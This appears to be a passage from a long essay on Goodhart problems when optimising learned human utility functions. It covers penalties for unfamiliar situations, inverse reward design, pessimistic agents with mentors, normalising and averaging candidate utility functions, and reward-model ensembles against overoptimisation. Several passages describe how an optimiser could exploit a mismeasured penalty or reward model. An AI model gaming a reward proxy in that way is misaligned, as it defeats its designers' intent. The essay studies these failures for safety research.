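If the utility function is bounded, the penalty can outweigh any possible gain. Let n units be worth 4 × (1 − e^(−n/400)). The first unit still adds about 0.01, but no number of units adds more than 4, which is less than the penalty of 5, so the system never chooses an action that is certain to lead to the unfamiliar situation. It may still risk ending up there, because a 10% chance lowers expected utility by only 0.5, which 54 units elsewhere would offset. The bound also rules out unfamiliar futures that are much better, and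 to choose it, the designer must know how much the good could ever be worth.

The alternative is a penalty that grows as the system moves away from the everyday range. Suppose each unit adds 0.01 to the utility and moves the world one step further away, and the penalty is 0.00001 times the square of the distance. The system then stops at 500 units, where the gain is 5 and the penalty is 2.5. This depends on measuring distance correctly. If the system finds a way to produce n units while raising the measured distance only to √n, the penalty is always a thousandth of the gain, so it never stops the system. A powerful search is likely to find such a route if there is one, because changes that the measure misses are not penalised.

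One measure Armstrong considered is the logarithm of a situation's probability under the model from training, so that less likely situations receive larger penalties. He thought a strict version would almost certainly be too restrictive. For example, if the date is a feature, the system could not act after training ended. Designers could exempt chosen features, but he warned that each exemption leaves more room for error.

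A commenter on *By default, avoid ambiguous distant situations* argued that the penalty doesn't need to be an axiom. The commenter reasoned that a system that greatly overestimates a situation's value will bring that situation about, while one that underestimates it only misses an opportunity, so a system should guess low when in doubt. Armstrong was asked four years later whether he agreed, and wrote that he believed he did.

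Suppose that the true values of options average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and that in unfamiliar territory the standard deviation of the error is as large as the estimate x itself. The formula for shrinking estimates then gives a corrected estimate of x / (1 + x²). An estimate of 1 shrinks to 0.5, one of 10 to about 0.1, and one of 100 to about 0.01. Above 1, a higher estimate makes an option less attractive. This penalty is better founded than a fixed one, but the designer has to know how quickly errors grow. The correction also moves estimates only towards the average, so unfamiliar situations look mediocre rather than bad unless the designer has reason to expect that they are usually bad.

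### Inferring where a reward function applies

A system could instead learn when not to trust its instructions. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the reward function that a designer writes as evidence about what the designer wants, and interprets it in light of the situations the designer had in mind. A robot that crosses grass and dirt to reach a target may have a reward function that doesn't penalise lava, because its designer never thought of lava.

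The robot assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well in training. The probability that a designer writes a given reward is proportional to e^(cV), where V is the true value of the behaviour that the reward produces in the training environment and c represents the designer's competence. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to infer the possible true rewards from the written one. Since the training environment contains no lava, a true reward that penalises lava fits the evidence as well as one that ignores it. The robot therefore remains uncertain about the value of lava, even after learning a good deal about the value of grass.

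Uncertainty alone does not make the robot careful. Suppose it assigns equal probability to a square of lava being worth −10, 0 or 10, and a detour would lower its total reward by 0.5. The average value of the square is 0, so a robot that maximises expected reward drives across. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot draw a sample of possible true rewards and choose the route with the highest worst-case reward across that sample, which leads it to go round the lava.

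"Inverse Reward Design" tests its method in a small grid world. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. Robots that used inverse reward design entered the lava less often than robots that took the written reward literally. The former also did better when two sensors that had always agreed in training disagreed, because they headed for a target that both sensors recognised.

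In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 numbers describing each square. The designer fitted a reward to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and targets. The robot still avoided lava, because rewards that penalised lava's unfamiliar numbers remained likely. All the methods did worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, since it sometimes labelled lava as a target. U_H could have the same problem, because a procedure that first sorts every situation into familiar human categories may discard the evidence that the situation is unfamiliar.

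The same reasoning would help with Nadia's captive friends. All her answers came from situations in which her friends could leave, so those answers show little about how much that freedom matters to her. A system that plans for the worst plausible case would not lock anyone up. However, this works only if one of the rewards the system considers is close to the true one, and the method considers only weighted sums of features. If no feature distinguishes captive friends from willing ones, the method can't help. It also treats everything unfamiliar alike, so the robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as carefully as lava.

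### Agents that respect precedent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, prove a much more general result about an idealised agent. The agent has a long list of world-models, each predicting the observations and rewards that follow from the agent's actions, and it updates their probabilities as it learns. At each step, it selects models from most to least probable until their combined probability exceeds β, then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models. A higher β includes more models and makes the agent more pessimistic.

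Such an agent would never learn much by itself, so it has a mentor, who may be a human. At each step the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its current beliefs, and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. The mentor chooses the action if that estimate exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if the agent's worst-case value is zero.

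The safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened. Let w be the agent's initial belief in the true world-model. For some positive constant c that depends on E, the probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (cw).

The proof uses a hypothetical second model that makes the same predictions as the true model until E happens, then predicts zero reward forever. No observation before E can distinguish the two models, so the second model's probability stays a fixed fraction c of the true model's. If β is high enough, the agent always includes the second model among those it considers. That model assigns zero value to any action that causes E, so the agent either does something else or defers to the mentor.

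Nobody has to describe E or even be able to recognise it, so the guarantee can cover disasters that nobody has imagined. But it requires a very high β. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, a 99% guarantee requires the agent to consider models that cover all but one ten-millionth of its belief. Letting the mentor choose actions for a long period would help by raising w, the agent's belief in the true model. If w rose to 0.9, the agent could ignore about 90 times as much of its belief.

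Despite its pessimism, the agent eventually collects at least as much reward as the mentor, and the probability that it defers falls to zero. It can also outperform the mentor. In one example, heads earns twice as much reward as tails, but the mentor chooses between them by flipping a fair coin. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time.

The theorem requires the true world to be among the agent's models, E to be simple enough for those models to detect, and rewards to stay within fixed limits. The rewards the agent actually receives must also never fall below some small positive amount. In general, the calculations are far too large for any computer. The guarantee applies whether E is good or bad, so it covers a first cure for a disease as well as a first catastrophe. Once the mentor has caused a harmful event, the theorem no longer protects against it.

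Pessimism is also harder to apply to U_H, because Cohen and Hutter's agent is uncertain about the world, not about a person's values. The agent gradually discards world-models that predict badly as it gains experience, so pessimism doesn't stop it from catching up with its mentor. But candidate utility functions don't make predictions that experience could refute, so a system that was pessimistic about them would stay equally pessimistic until it received more human judgements.

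### Noticing an unfamiliar situation

An AI can apply a default for unfamiliar situations only if it recognises them. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* sets out a research agenda based on detecting such situations and asking for help or falling back on something safe. The paper describes experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level during training. The trained agent collects it about 95% of the time. When the researchers move the coin, the agent jumps over it and carries on to the right-hand wall.

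In experiments published in 2026, Plaut and his collaborators let the agent hand over to a mentor when a detector signalled trouble. Several established methods, including one based on an ensemble of models, did no better than asking for help at random. Two simple rules did best: the agent asks for help when the probability of its most likely action falls below a threshold, or it asks with a fixed probability at every step. The second rule works only because time spent going to the wrong place does no damage in this game, whereas a serious mistake would.

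Plaut suggests that the detectors fail because a small yellow object in a new place is a subtler change than those they were designed for. The change barely alters the image, but it is crucial for identifying the goal because "get the coin" and "go right" now conflict. This favours Armstrong's idea of looking for disagreement between possible reward functions over looking for unusual inputs. But the ensemble's failure suggests that the disagreement has to be between the right alternatives, since an ensemble whose models have all learned to go right will show no disagreement.

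Results with language models are more encouraging. Plaut and his collaborators told 12 models to stop if they could not rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely. On 144 tasks with simulated tools, the average safety score rose by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, while helpfulness fell by only 0.03. The team had not yet compared this with an instruction that mentioned safety but not stopping, so it is unclear how much the option to stop contributed.

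These experiments test agents, and the coin in the game reveals when an agent has made a mistake. Detecting when a learned model of someone's preferences has left its range is probably harder, because there is often no agreed score that would reveal the mistake.

Plaut also describes two theorems. With a mentor, an agent can come close to the mentor's performance while asking for help less and less often, provided it can measure exactly how similar a new situation is to earlier ones and what it has learned carries over to similar cases. Without a mentor, an agent with a safe fallback can gradually explore outwards from familiar situations, provided that situations arrive at random and rewards don't drop suddenly as situations become stranger. But an extreme optimiser chooses its own situations, so it would tend to pick those where the measure of similarity is wrong.

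### The case against worst-case rules

Inverse reward design and the pessimistic agent both plan for the worst case. Armstrong argued against such rules in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*. If a designer has good reason to think a worst-case rule would avoid some problem, the designer can ask how bad the problem is and how much it would be worth giving up to avoid it. The designer can then include the answer in a probability-weighted sum of the candidate utility functions, which guards against the problem and also lets the designer weigh it against everything else.

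A worst-case rule ignores how unlikely the worst case is, and the result may be terrible. Suppose that the valuable things in a future add up to 1,000,000, but there is one chance in a thousand that they are all worthless unless some further variable is positive, and that variable is currently negative. An action would reduce the 1,000,000 to 1, but have one chance in a billion of making the variable positive. The action raises the expected value in the worst case from 0 to a billionth, so the worst-case rule favours it. It lowers the probability-weighted sum from 999,000 to about 1, so that sum counts against it. The 1,000,000 could be any number, so there is no limit to how much value the worst-case rule might give up.

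The usual defence of a worst-case rule is that it needs less knowledge, because nobody has to say how probable each candidate is. Armstrong partly accepts this, conceding that people may be too clever when they try to account for all their preferences, and that a simpler rule might then be safer in practice. An AI could in principle correct for this tendency, but its designers may not know how to program it to. Even so, he thinks the weighted sum would probably be safer.

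His argument shows that a good enough weighted sum exists if the designer can state the reason for caution and quantify it, but not that anyone can quantify it. A designer may have good reason to think their probabilities are unreliable in strange situations without knowing which ones are wrong, or by how much. If they give a disastrous reading a probability of one in a million when it deserves one in a hundred, a weighted sum may accept the risk of disaster for a modest gain. A worst-case rule makes the same decision at either probability.

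But a worst-case rule does need a list of candidate readings, and one absurd candidate can block everything. Designers usually keep absurd candidates out by using probabilities, through β in the pessimistic agent and through sampling in inverse reward design. A reading with a probability of 0.1% has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 100, but a 99% chance of appearing in a sample of 5,000. So a decision about computing time can determine how cautious the robot is. A worst-case rule makes most sense when the designers trust their list of readings much more than their probabilities, and when the system has an acceptable fallback.

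### Paralysis and the choice of baseline

Like a minimum over components, a worst-case rule needs the candidates to share a zero point. Suppose one candidate rates leaving things alone at 0 and a proposed change at 4, while another rates them at 0 and −1. The rule rejects the change, but would accept it if the designer added 10 to both of the second candidate's ratings.

In an appendix, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare three ways of fixing the zero point. If the starting state is worth zero under every candidate, the robot tends to stay where it is when it is very uncertain. If the average result in training is worth zero, the robot tries to reproduce what it would have experienced there. The third method measures each route against the other available routes. The training average worked best in their tests, they think because the test maps closely resembled the training map. They expect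 the best choice to depend on the situation.

If the starting state is worth zero under every candidate, the system can easily become paralysed, because it acts only if no candidate rates the change as a loss. Suppose each of 50 candidates independently has a 10% chance of rating a worthwhile change as a loss. The chance that none of them does is about 0.5%. Real candidates' ratings would agree more often, since they all fit the same judgements, but they are likely to differ most on large changes, including the most valuable ones.

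Leaving things alone can also have two meanings. If Nadia's father has an illness that will get worse without treatment, a system that measures change from his present condition will try to keep him as he is. A system that measures change from what would happen if it did nothing will count even a successful treatment as a change. The present condition seems the better baseline here, but a system that uses it would also try to prevent his ordinary ageing.

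Asking a human can avoid some of this paralysis when the situation is unfamiliar to the system but not to people. If the situation is a siren world, people's judgements are unreliable too, and the system needs a fallback that doesn't depend on their approval. A safe fallback may also stop being safe once the system has begun to act. A surgical robot can decline an operation that it doesn't understand, but it can't safely stop halfway through. It would therefore need to check before each step that somebody could still take over if the next one turned out to be unfamiliar.

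## Averaging over several plausible syntheses

Averaging gives every candidate utility function some influence on each decision, whereas under a worst-case rule only the most pessimistic one affects the decision. Designers run many synthesis procedures on the same person's judgements, and the system maximises a probability-weighted sum of the resulting functions, called a mixture, or combines them in some other way.

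The case for averaging is that every synthesis procedure contains choices that the person's judgements don't settle. For Nadia, a designer has to decide where the friendship scale ends and whether company counts if her friends can't leave. If the designer uses only one procedure, a choice made for convenience could decide her whole future. Averaging over a hundred procedures that make these choices differently should make each choice matter much less. Whether it does depends on how the designers generate the syntheses, put them on a common scale and combine them.

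### Which syntheses to include

Philosophers have studied the very similar problem of how to act when you are unsure which moral theory is right. The simplest answer is to follow the theory you find most probable. Newberry and Ord (2021) describe a serious objection in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. Suppose you are 90% sure that some form of utilitarianism is true and 10% sure of egoism, but utilitarianism comes in ten versions that seem equally plausible. Each version then has a probability of only 9%, so you follow egoism.

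A designer who picked the most probable synthesis would have the same problem. A mixture avoids it, since ten nearly identical syntheses with 9% each have as much influence together as one with 90%. But it still depends on how the designers drew up their list. Suppose they write 90 procedures that add goods together and 10 that multiply them, and give all 100 the same probability. Addition then gets 90% of the weight, perhaps only because additive procedures are easier to write. The designers could give the two types equal weight instead, but somebody else might divide the procedures into types differently. Averaging makes each choice less important but introduces a new arbitrary choice about the list.

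### How the rules score one another's choices

The example of the person who cares about comfort, friendship and knowledge shows how much averaging can achieve. Four rules, each with a different value of r, gave four different divisions of 300 units among the three goods. The table lists each division's score under all four rules, as a percentage of the best possible score under that rule.

| Division (comfort, friendship, knowledge) | r = 1 | r = 0.5 | r = 0 | r = −1 |
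|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300, 0, 0 (best for r = 1) | 100% | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| 139, 107, 54 (best for r = 0.5) | 89% | 100% | 98% | 92% |
| 120, 105, 75 (best for r = 0) | 86% | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| 110, 103, 87 (best for r = −1) | 85% | 98% | 100% | 100% |

If the designer chooses r = 0 when the right rule is r = 1, the person loses 14% of the attainable value, whereas the opposite mistake loses all of it. If the four rules are equally likely, the balanced division of 120, 105 and 75 scores 96% on average, and the division that puts everything into comfort scores 37%.

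The probabilities don't have to be accurate for this to work. Suppose that only r = 1 and r = 0 are possible, with probabilities p and 1 − p, and the system must choose between 300 units of comfort and the balanced division. The first option scores 120 under r = 1 and 0 under r = 0, while the second scores 103.5 and 101.8. The first has the higher expected score only if 120p > 103.5p + 101.8(1 − p), which requires p to be above about 86%. With any estimate of p below that, the system avoids the life without friends.

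That calculation used each rule's scores without rescaling them. If the designer first rescales the rules so that the best attainable score is 1 under each, the threshold becomes 88%. The scale hardly matters here because the four rules already agree about small changes when the person has 10 units of each good. Syntheses produced by very different procedures usually won't agree in this way, so the choice of scale may matter more for them.

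### Putting syntheses on a common scale

A badly chosen scale can let one synthesis determine the whole mixture's choices. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2020) gives an extreme example. Someone has 99.9999% credence in utilitarianism and 0.0001% in a view on which lying is wrong unless it does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. If the scales are set so that a life has the same value on both views, the person should almost never lie, even to save billions of people.

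MacAskill and colleagues therefore want equally probable theories to have "equal say", meaning roughly equal influence over decisions. One objection is that nobody can be unfair to a theory, and that if a decision matters little under a theory, we should represent it that way. This objection has less force for syntheses, because there is usually no fact about how strong the preferences in one synthesis are compared with those in another. The designers have to choose a scale anyway, so they can reasonably consider its effects.

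There are three main ways to normalise the functions. Range normalisation gives every function the same distance between its best and worst outcomes. Variance normalisation gives every function the same variance, a measure of how widely its values spread around their average. The third method gives every function the same distance between its average outcome and its best one.

Suppose there are 100 equally probable outcomes and three utility functions that assign each outcome either 0 or 1. The first assigns 1 to half the outcomes, the second assigns 1 to only one outcome (a "jackpot"), and the third assigns 0 to only one outcome (a "disaster"). The table shows the gap between each function's two values after each kind of normalisation.

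| Function | Equal range | Equal variance | Equal distance from average to best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes half the outcomes | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Likes one outcome in 100 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Dislikes one outcome in 100 | 1 | 10 | 100 |

Variance normalisation makes rare outcomes, good or bad, count heavily. If the jackpot had a probability of one in a million, the gap between it and the other outcomes would be about 1,000. This is a problem under extreme optimisation, because the system searches for such outcomes and a badly extended synthesis may well assign one of them a very high value. Range normalisation limits the gap to 1. Fixing the distance from average to best also limits how far any outcome can rise above the average, but it lets a rare disaster count enormously. A cautious designer might welcome that, though it also lets one synthesis that absurdly rates some outcome as a disaster outweigh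 nearly all the others.

MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer variance normalisation. They make "equal say" precise in two ways and find that only variance normalisation follows from reasonable assumptions in both. But they wanted a general standard for decisions under moral uncertainty, not a way to protect a system from its own search. For U_H, limiting jackpots seems to me to matter more than this elegance, so range normalisation looks safer.

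A further drawback of range normalisation is that a synthesis with one extreme value loses most of its influence over ordinary choices. Suppose nine of Nadia's ten syntheses rate an ordinary life at 8 and a future with captive friends at −30, while the tenth rates them at 8 and 1,000. The plain average is 8 for the ordinary life and 73 for captivity. If each synthesis is rescaled to run from 0 to 1 over these two futures, the averages become 0.9 and 0.1, so the system leaves her friends alone. But the tenth synthesis now gives almost equal values to all ordinary lives, so it has almost no influence on which job Nadia takes. A synthesis that rates some outcome as truly terrible will likewise have much less influence over ordinary goods than one that doesn't. A commenter on Armstrong's post *Intertheoretic utility comparison* made this complaint.

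The commenter suggested that a dollar should have the same value under every theory, so that remote possibilities don't determine the scale. The three-goods rules share a scale of this kind. It works well for everyday choices, but it doesn't limit the value a synthesis can assign to a strange future. Even if all ten syntheses assigned the same value to a small pay rise, the tenth could still assign 1,000 to captivity.

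### What the scales distort

Armstrong reports in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that he, MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord found no normalisation method that was better than the others in every way. He likes normalising by the distance from average to best, because an agent's job is to move the world from a random outcome to the best one. But this method is sensitive to how somebody lists the options. Suppose that one synthesis rates options A and B at 1 and 0, and another rates them at 0 and 1, so both have the same influence. Adding a second copy of B to the list lowers the average to 1/3 for the first synthesis and raises it to 2/3 for the second, which gives the second twice as much influence as the first.

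A stranger fault of variance normalisation is that irrelevant information can change a synthesis's weight. Suppose the system will face one of two equally likely choices, and each synthesis places value on the outcome of only one of them. If the system faces the choice that matters under the first synthesis, it will first learn whether a distant star is slightly redder or bluer than expected. Its policy can now depend on the star's colour, which reduces the variance of the first synthesis's values across the possible policies. Variance normalisation compensates by multiplying that synthesis's weight by about 1.4, even though neither synthesis places any value on the star's colour.

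Range normalisation avoids both faults, which surprised Armstrong because he considers it the crudest method. But all of these methods are vulnerable to misreporting and can let an option that nobody chooses affect the decision.

Designers must also decide whether to normalise once or afresh for each decision. Normalising afresh is much easier, because nobody has to survey every possible outcome, but MacAskill and colleagues prove that it can produce circular choices. Suppose there are three equally probable syntheses of Nadia's preferences. From best to worst, the first ranks her job options as bank, school, small firm, the second as school, small firm, bank, and the third as small firm, bank, school. When only two jobs are available, normalisation gives every synthesis the same gap between them, so the decision is a majority vote. The bank then beats the school, the school beats the firm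 and the firm beats the bank, which is the kind of circular preference that a utility function is supposed to prevent.

Normalising once avoids the circle but can make the mixture depend heavily on what the system knew at the time. In a comment on Armstrong's *Best utility normalisation method to date?* (2019), a reader imagined normalising before anyone knows the size of the universe. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the universe can hold 100,000 people and a 99% chance that it can hold only one. A synthesis that values total well-being has average stakes of about 1,000, so normalising divides its values by about 1,000. It then has about a hundred times as much influence as a synthesis that values average well-being if the universe turns out to be large, but only about a thousandth as much if it turns out to be small. Armstrong considered a separate normalisation for each size but had no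 satisfactory answer.

The post proposes a different reference point, the "random dictator", a policy that picks one synthesis at random, according to the probabilities, and does whatever that synthesis ranks highest. The post then rescales each synthesis by the difference between its maximum utility and its expected utility under the random dictator. Adding copies of an option, or options that every synthesis rejects, no longer affects the result.

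But the method counts probability twice. Take two syntheses with incompatible goals and probabilities of 90% and 10%. The random dictator achieves 90% of the first synthesis's best outcome in expectation, so the first synthesis has a distance of only 0.1, and rescaling multiplies its values by 10. The second has a distance of 0.9, so its values grow by a factor of only 1.1. After weighting by probability, the first synthesis has 81 times as much influence as the second, although it is only 9 times as probable. Armstrong saw the problem but wasn't sure how serious it was. It seems serious for averaging, because the method adds to the advantage of whichever type of procedure the designers happened to write most often.

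### Sums, products and bargains

Even when people agree on the candidates and their probabilities, the method of combining them can change the decision. Newberry and Ord illustrate this with Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She assigns 40% probability to a view on which only human welfare matters, which favours the pie. She assigns 30% to a view that counts vertebrates but not clams, 10% to one that counts all animals, and 20% to an absolute ban on pork. If she follows her most probable view, she chooses the pie. If she chooses the dish most likely to be permissible, she picks the linguine, at 50%. If she maximises expected value, she probably picks the curry, because much more is at stake under the views on which the other dishes are wrong than the pleasure of one meal.

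For the three goods, a system can also choose a division that isn't best under any single rule. The next table gives the divisions that three methods select when only r = 1 and r = 0 are possible. Each rule's scores run from 0 for having nothing to 1 for the best attainable result. The weighted sum multiplies each score by its rule's probability and adds the results. The geometric mean raises each score to the power of its rule's probability and multiplies the results. The minimum ignores probability and maximises the lower score.

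| Probability of r = 1 | Weighted sum | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 136, 104, 60 | 138, 104, 58 | 173, 91, 36 |
| 90% | 240, 47, 13 | 221, 61, 18 | 173, 91, 36 |
| 99% | 299.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 290, 8, 2 | 173, 91, 36 |

At 50%, the weighted sum and the geometric mean give almost the same division. At 99%, the weighted sum leaves the person with a fifth of a unit of friendship. It never removes a good completely, because under r = 0 the first tiny amount of a missing good is extremely valuable, but it leaves so little friendship that its division scores only 3% under r = 0, compared with 23% for the geometric mean's. The minimum's division scores 92% under both rules, so the person loses 8% if r = 1 is right.

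The geometric mean gives more protection to an improbable synthesis because a score near zero greatly lowers the whole product. For the same reason, it needs a meaningful zero and can't handle negative scores. If every available future scores exactly zero under at least one synthesis, every product is zero and the system has no basis for choosing among them. A long list of syntheses makes this more likely. A minimum over syntheses fails in the same way, and a soft minimum again requires the designer to decide which levels are equally bad.

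Bargaining theory has methods that choose the scale and the compromise together. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the gains over a default outcome. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same share of the largest gain it could have had. If the default is to have nothing, the Nash solution selects 138, 104 and 58 units, the same division as the geometric mean at 50%, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution selects 173, 91 and 36, the same division as the minimum. The result depends heavily on the default, though. If the default is the balanced life of 120, 105 and 75 units, no change improves the score under both rules, so bargaining leaves everything as it is.

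Newberry and Ord develop an idea that Nick Bostrom first suggested in 2006, a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates negotiate and then vote, and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, so a majority can't simply ignore everyone else. The delegates don't need a common scale, because each compares deals and gambles by its own theory.

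A small minority can get only modest protection. Suppose 90 delegates represent r = 1 and 10 represent r = 0. Without a deal, there is a 90% chance of 300 units of comfort and a 10% chance of the balanced division. This gamble is worth 98.6% of the maximum under r = 1 and 10% under r = 0. Both groups would prefer a division of 284, 13 and 3, which scores 99% under r = 1 and 31% under r = 0. But no deal the majority would accept gives more than about 39% under r = 0, whereas the weighted sum's division gives 64%. Newberry and Ord also allow delegates to trade votes on different issues, which could help the minority in ordinary politics but would help less if a single act of optimisation settled everything at once.

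### When a mixture favours an extreme

The three-goods mixture compromises over a wide range of probabilities, but some mixtures never do. For example, Armstrong's robot in "When Goodharting is optimal" settles at the left end of a row of three squares. It gives the reward function for the left end a probability of 50.1% and the one for the right end 49.9%, and it can't learn any more. The difference of 0.2 percentage points is enough to make the second function irrelevant to where the robot settles.

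Armstrong argues that maximising the more probable function scores higher on both functions if we judge the policy before anyone knows which will be more probable, even though it looks like a Goodhart effect. If each function has an even chance of being the more probable one, this policy gives each half of its maximum on average. A robot that walks back and forth spends half its time in the middle square, so each function gets only a quarter of its maximum.

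The argument fails if the function people want tends to receive a low probability, for example because the learning process favours simple functions. It also fails if that function is harder to satisfy than its rivals. With many candidates, the system will put its effort into the few that are easy to optimise and not too improbable. Range normalisation only partly solves this second problem, though Armstrong thinks it solves it completely. It equalises the best attainable scores but not the effort needed to reach them, so a system with limited resources can still favour a function that reaches 90% of its maximum with little effort.

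Adding two squares makes a compromise possible. Suppose one scores 0.7 under the left function and 0.5 under the right one, and the other scores the reverse. When the left function's probability is 50.1%, the first square is worth 0.501 × 0.7 + 0.499 × 0.5 = 0.60, compared with 0.50 for the left end. The robot therefore goes to the first square, and would prefer the left end only if the left function's probability rose above 62.5%.

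In Armstrong's antagonistic example, one square is worth 1.5 under the left function and −0.1 under the right one, and another square has the reverse values. With 50.1% of the weight on the left function, the robot chooses the first square, which has a weighted value of 0.70, and actively harms the interests that the right function represents. The square's two values add up to 1.4, compared with 1.2 for the compromise square, so a nearly equal weighting favours it despite the harm. If the loss were 10 instead of 0.1, the square's weighted value would be about −4.2 and the robot would avoid it.

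These cases differ in the shape of the Pareto boundary, the set of outcomes where no function can score higher without another scoring lower. Suppose two functions each score between 0 and 1. If the boundary is a quarter circle curving outward from zero, maximising a mixture with probabilities of 50.1% and 49.9% gives each function a score of about 0.71. Raising the first function's probability to 60% changes the scores to 0.83 and 0.55, so small errors in the probabilities have small effects. If the boundary is a straight line where the scores add up to 1, the first function scores 1 when its probability is 50.1% and 0 when it is 49.9%.

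A boundary that curves inwards also produces extremes, and other methods of combining the functions don't help much here. If the best even compromise gives each function 0.25, the geometric mean and the minimum may select it, but tossing a coin between the two extremes would give each function 0.5 on average. However the coin lands, though, the outcome is worthless under one of the functions. If one of the functions represents something a person can't do without, the higher average isn't worth a 50% chance of losing it.

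The boundary for r = 1 and r = 0 bulges outwards because the r = 0 rule has diminishing returns. A person can give up a little comfort for a large gain in their life's score under r = 0. Armstrong expects trouble when functions directly oppose each other, such as "keep people happy" and negative utilitarianism, under which only reducing suffering matters and it may therefore be better if nobody exists. He says competition for resources is less of a problem, since most of the economy consists of exchanges in which both sides gain.

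Averaging over more syntheses can make it easier for a compromise to win. Suppose that ten equally probable syntheses each give a score of 1 to a different favourite future, which the other nine rate at 0. Each favourite then averages 0.1, so a future that all ten rate at 0.2 would beat every one of them. The system would choose that future even though every synthesis considers it only a fifth as good as its favourite.

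In *Very different, very adequate outcomes*, Armstrong suggests that the exact probabilities often don't matter. He imagines an AI that maximises qP + (1 − q)H, where P represents a person's preferences and H their pleasure. At q = 5%, the person is generally happy, and gets what they prefer if it doesn't make them unhappy. At q = 95%, they get anything they prefer that doesn't cause huge misery. He considers these very different futures acceptable. However, near q = 0 people are happy but have no say in their lives, and near q = 1 they may be miserable even though their preferences are satisfied.

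A commenter asked why 5% isn't already too close to zero. If moving from 100% to 5% halves the value of P, and P is the right function, the loss is as bad as a 50% risk of extinction. Armstrong replied that no value of q is the true one, but he agreed that his argument was too vague and said that a smooth minimum might be better. The three-goods table supports the commenter's doubt. Under the weighted sum, a rule with a probability of 10% keeps 64% of its value, while a rule with a probability of 1% keeps almost nothing. The limits of the safe range depend on the shape of the boundary. If the boundary is straight, there is no safe range, because every value of q except 50% gives everything to one function.

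### Tests with groups of reward models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested averaging on reward models of the kind used to train chatbots in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). They trained ensembles of five models and compared three ways of combining the scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. The penalty was the variance of the scores multiplied by a constant λ.

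Suppose that all five models give one answer a score of 2, while another answer gets 1, 1, 1, 1 and 8. The second answer has a higher average, 2.4 against 2, but a lower minimum, 1 against 2. With λ = 0.5, the penalty reduces the second answer's score to about −1.5, so the first answer also wins under this method. But at this λ, if one model's score is already more than 1 above the average, raising it further lowers the combined score. A powerful optimiser could therefore increase the combined score by making an outcome worse according to the model that scores it highest.

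Coste and colleagues measured success against a much larger reward model, with 7 billion parameters, which they treated as the true standard. This model also supplied the preferences that trained the smaller models, and in some experiments they reversed 25% of these preferences to imitate human disagreement. They then optimised a language model's answers by two methods.

The simpler method generates many answers and keeps the one with the highest combined score. With up to 12,500 answers per question, using the lowest score or the disagreement penalty produced no overoptimisation, meaning true quality never fell as the search grew. Using the average also avoided overoptimisation with clean data, but not when 25% of the preferences were wrong. Compared with the typical result from a single reward model, ensembles improved final quality by up to about 30% with clean data and 75% with noisy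 data.

The other method, reinforcement learning, changes the language model itself. Using the lowest score or penalising disagreement reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a small penalty for moving away from the original model eliminated it without noticeably reducing quality. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which substantially reduced quality. Averaging several reward models therefore works best when combined with a limit on optimisation.

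A large ensemble may not be necessary. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) used three members, citing earlier work that found no gain from four or five. It also tested a design that needs fewer computing resources, in which one model produces three separate scores. Under ordinary reinforcement learning with a single reward model, true quality rose and then fell. The three-score design largely prevented the fall.

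These results are encouraging about random errors, but the ensembles had little variety. The five models in each of Coste and colleagues' ensembles started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same data, differing only in the random starting values of their final layer and the order in which they saw the examples. Using the lowest score works if at least one member doesn't overestimate the answer. If the data make all five overestimate it equally, the average and the lowest score are both too high, and the variance is zero. Plaut's ensemble may have failed in CoinRun for a similar reason.

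An ensemble of syntheses could easily have the same weakness. Suppose five procedures all add the three goods and differ only in the weight they give comfort, which ranges from 0.38 to 0.42 and is always higher than the weight of friendship or knowledge. Maximising any of the resulting utility functions puts all 300 units into comfort, and so does maximising their average or their lowest score. Adding five more procedures of this type would not change this allocation, but adding one that multiplied the goods would bring back some friendship and knowledge.

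## Whether uncertainty about the right synthesis is enough

To remove errors that all their procedures share, the designers could add more procedures and more kinds of doubt until they had represented everything they know about how their guesses might be wrong. Armstrong (2019) argues in *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem* that if they did this well, no Goodhart problem would remain. The system could then maximise expected utility, with no worst-case rule and no limit on its search.

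### A best guess and an account of its errors

Armstrong starts from a difference between an AI and an employee. A company's owners may tie a manager's pay to the share price because they can check it. If they used a long, subtle description of success instead, a manager who knew the business better than they did would have more ways to cheat. An AI that has a function as its own goal doesn't need this kind of check, so its designers needn't choose something measurable. They can give it their best guess at what people value and a description of how that guess might be wrong.

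An AI that treats "avoid X" only as an instruction turns to the nearest unblocked strategy, but one that treats it as evidence of what its designers want has reason to think they would object to similar things too. In Armstrong's example, a robot loses 1 point for every turn before it reaches a flag and 100 points for running over a baby. The floor also holds objects of six unfamiliar kinds. The robot infers from human-labelled examples that people care about one in six of these objects, and that it loses 10 points for crushing one of those. It picks a route that takes nine turns and crosses two objects, with an expected score of −9 − 10 × 2/6, or about −12.3.

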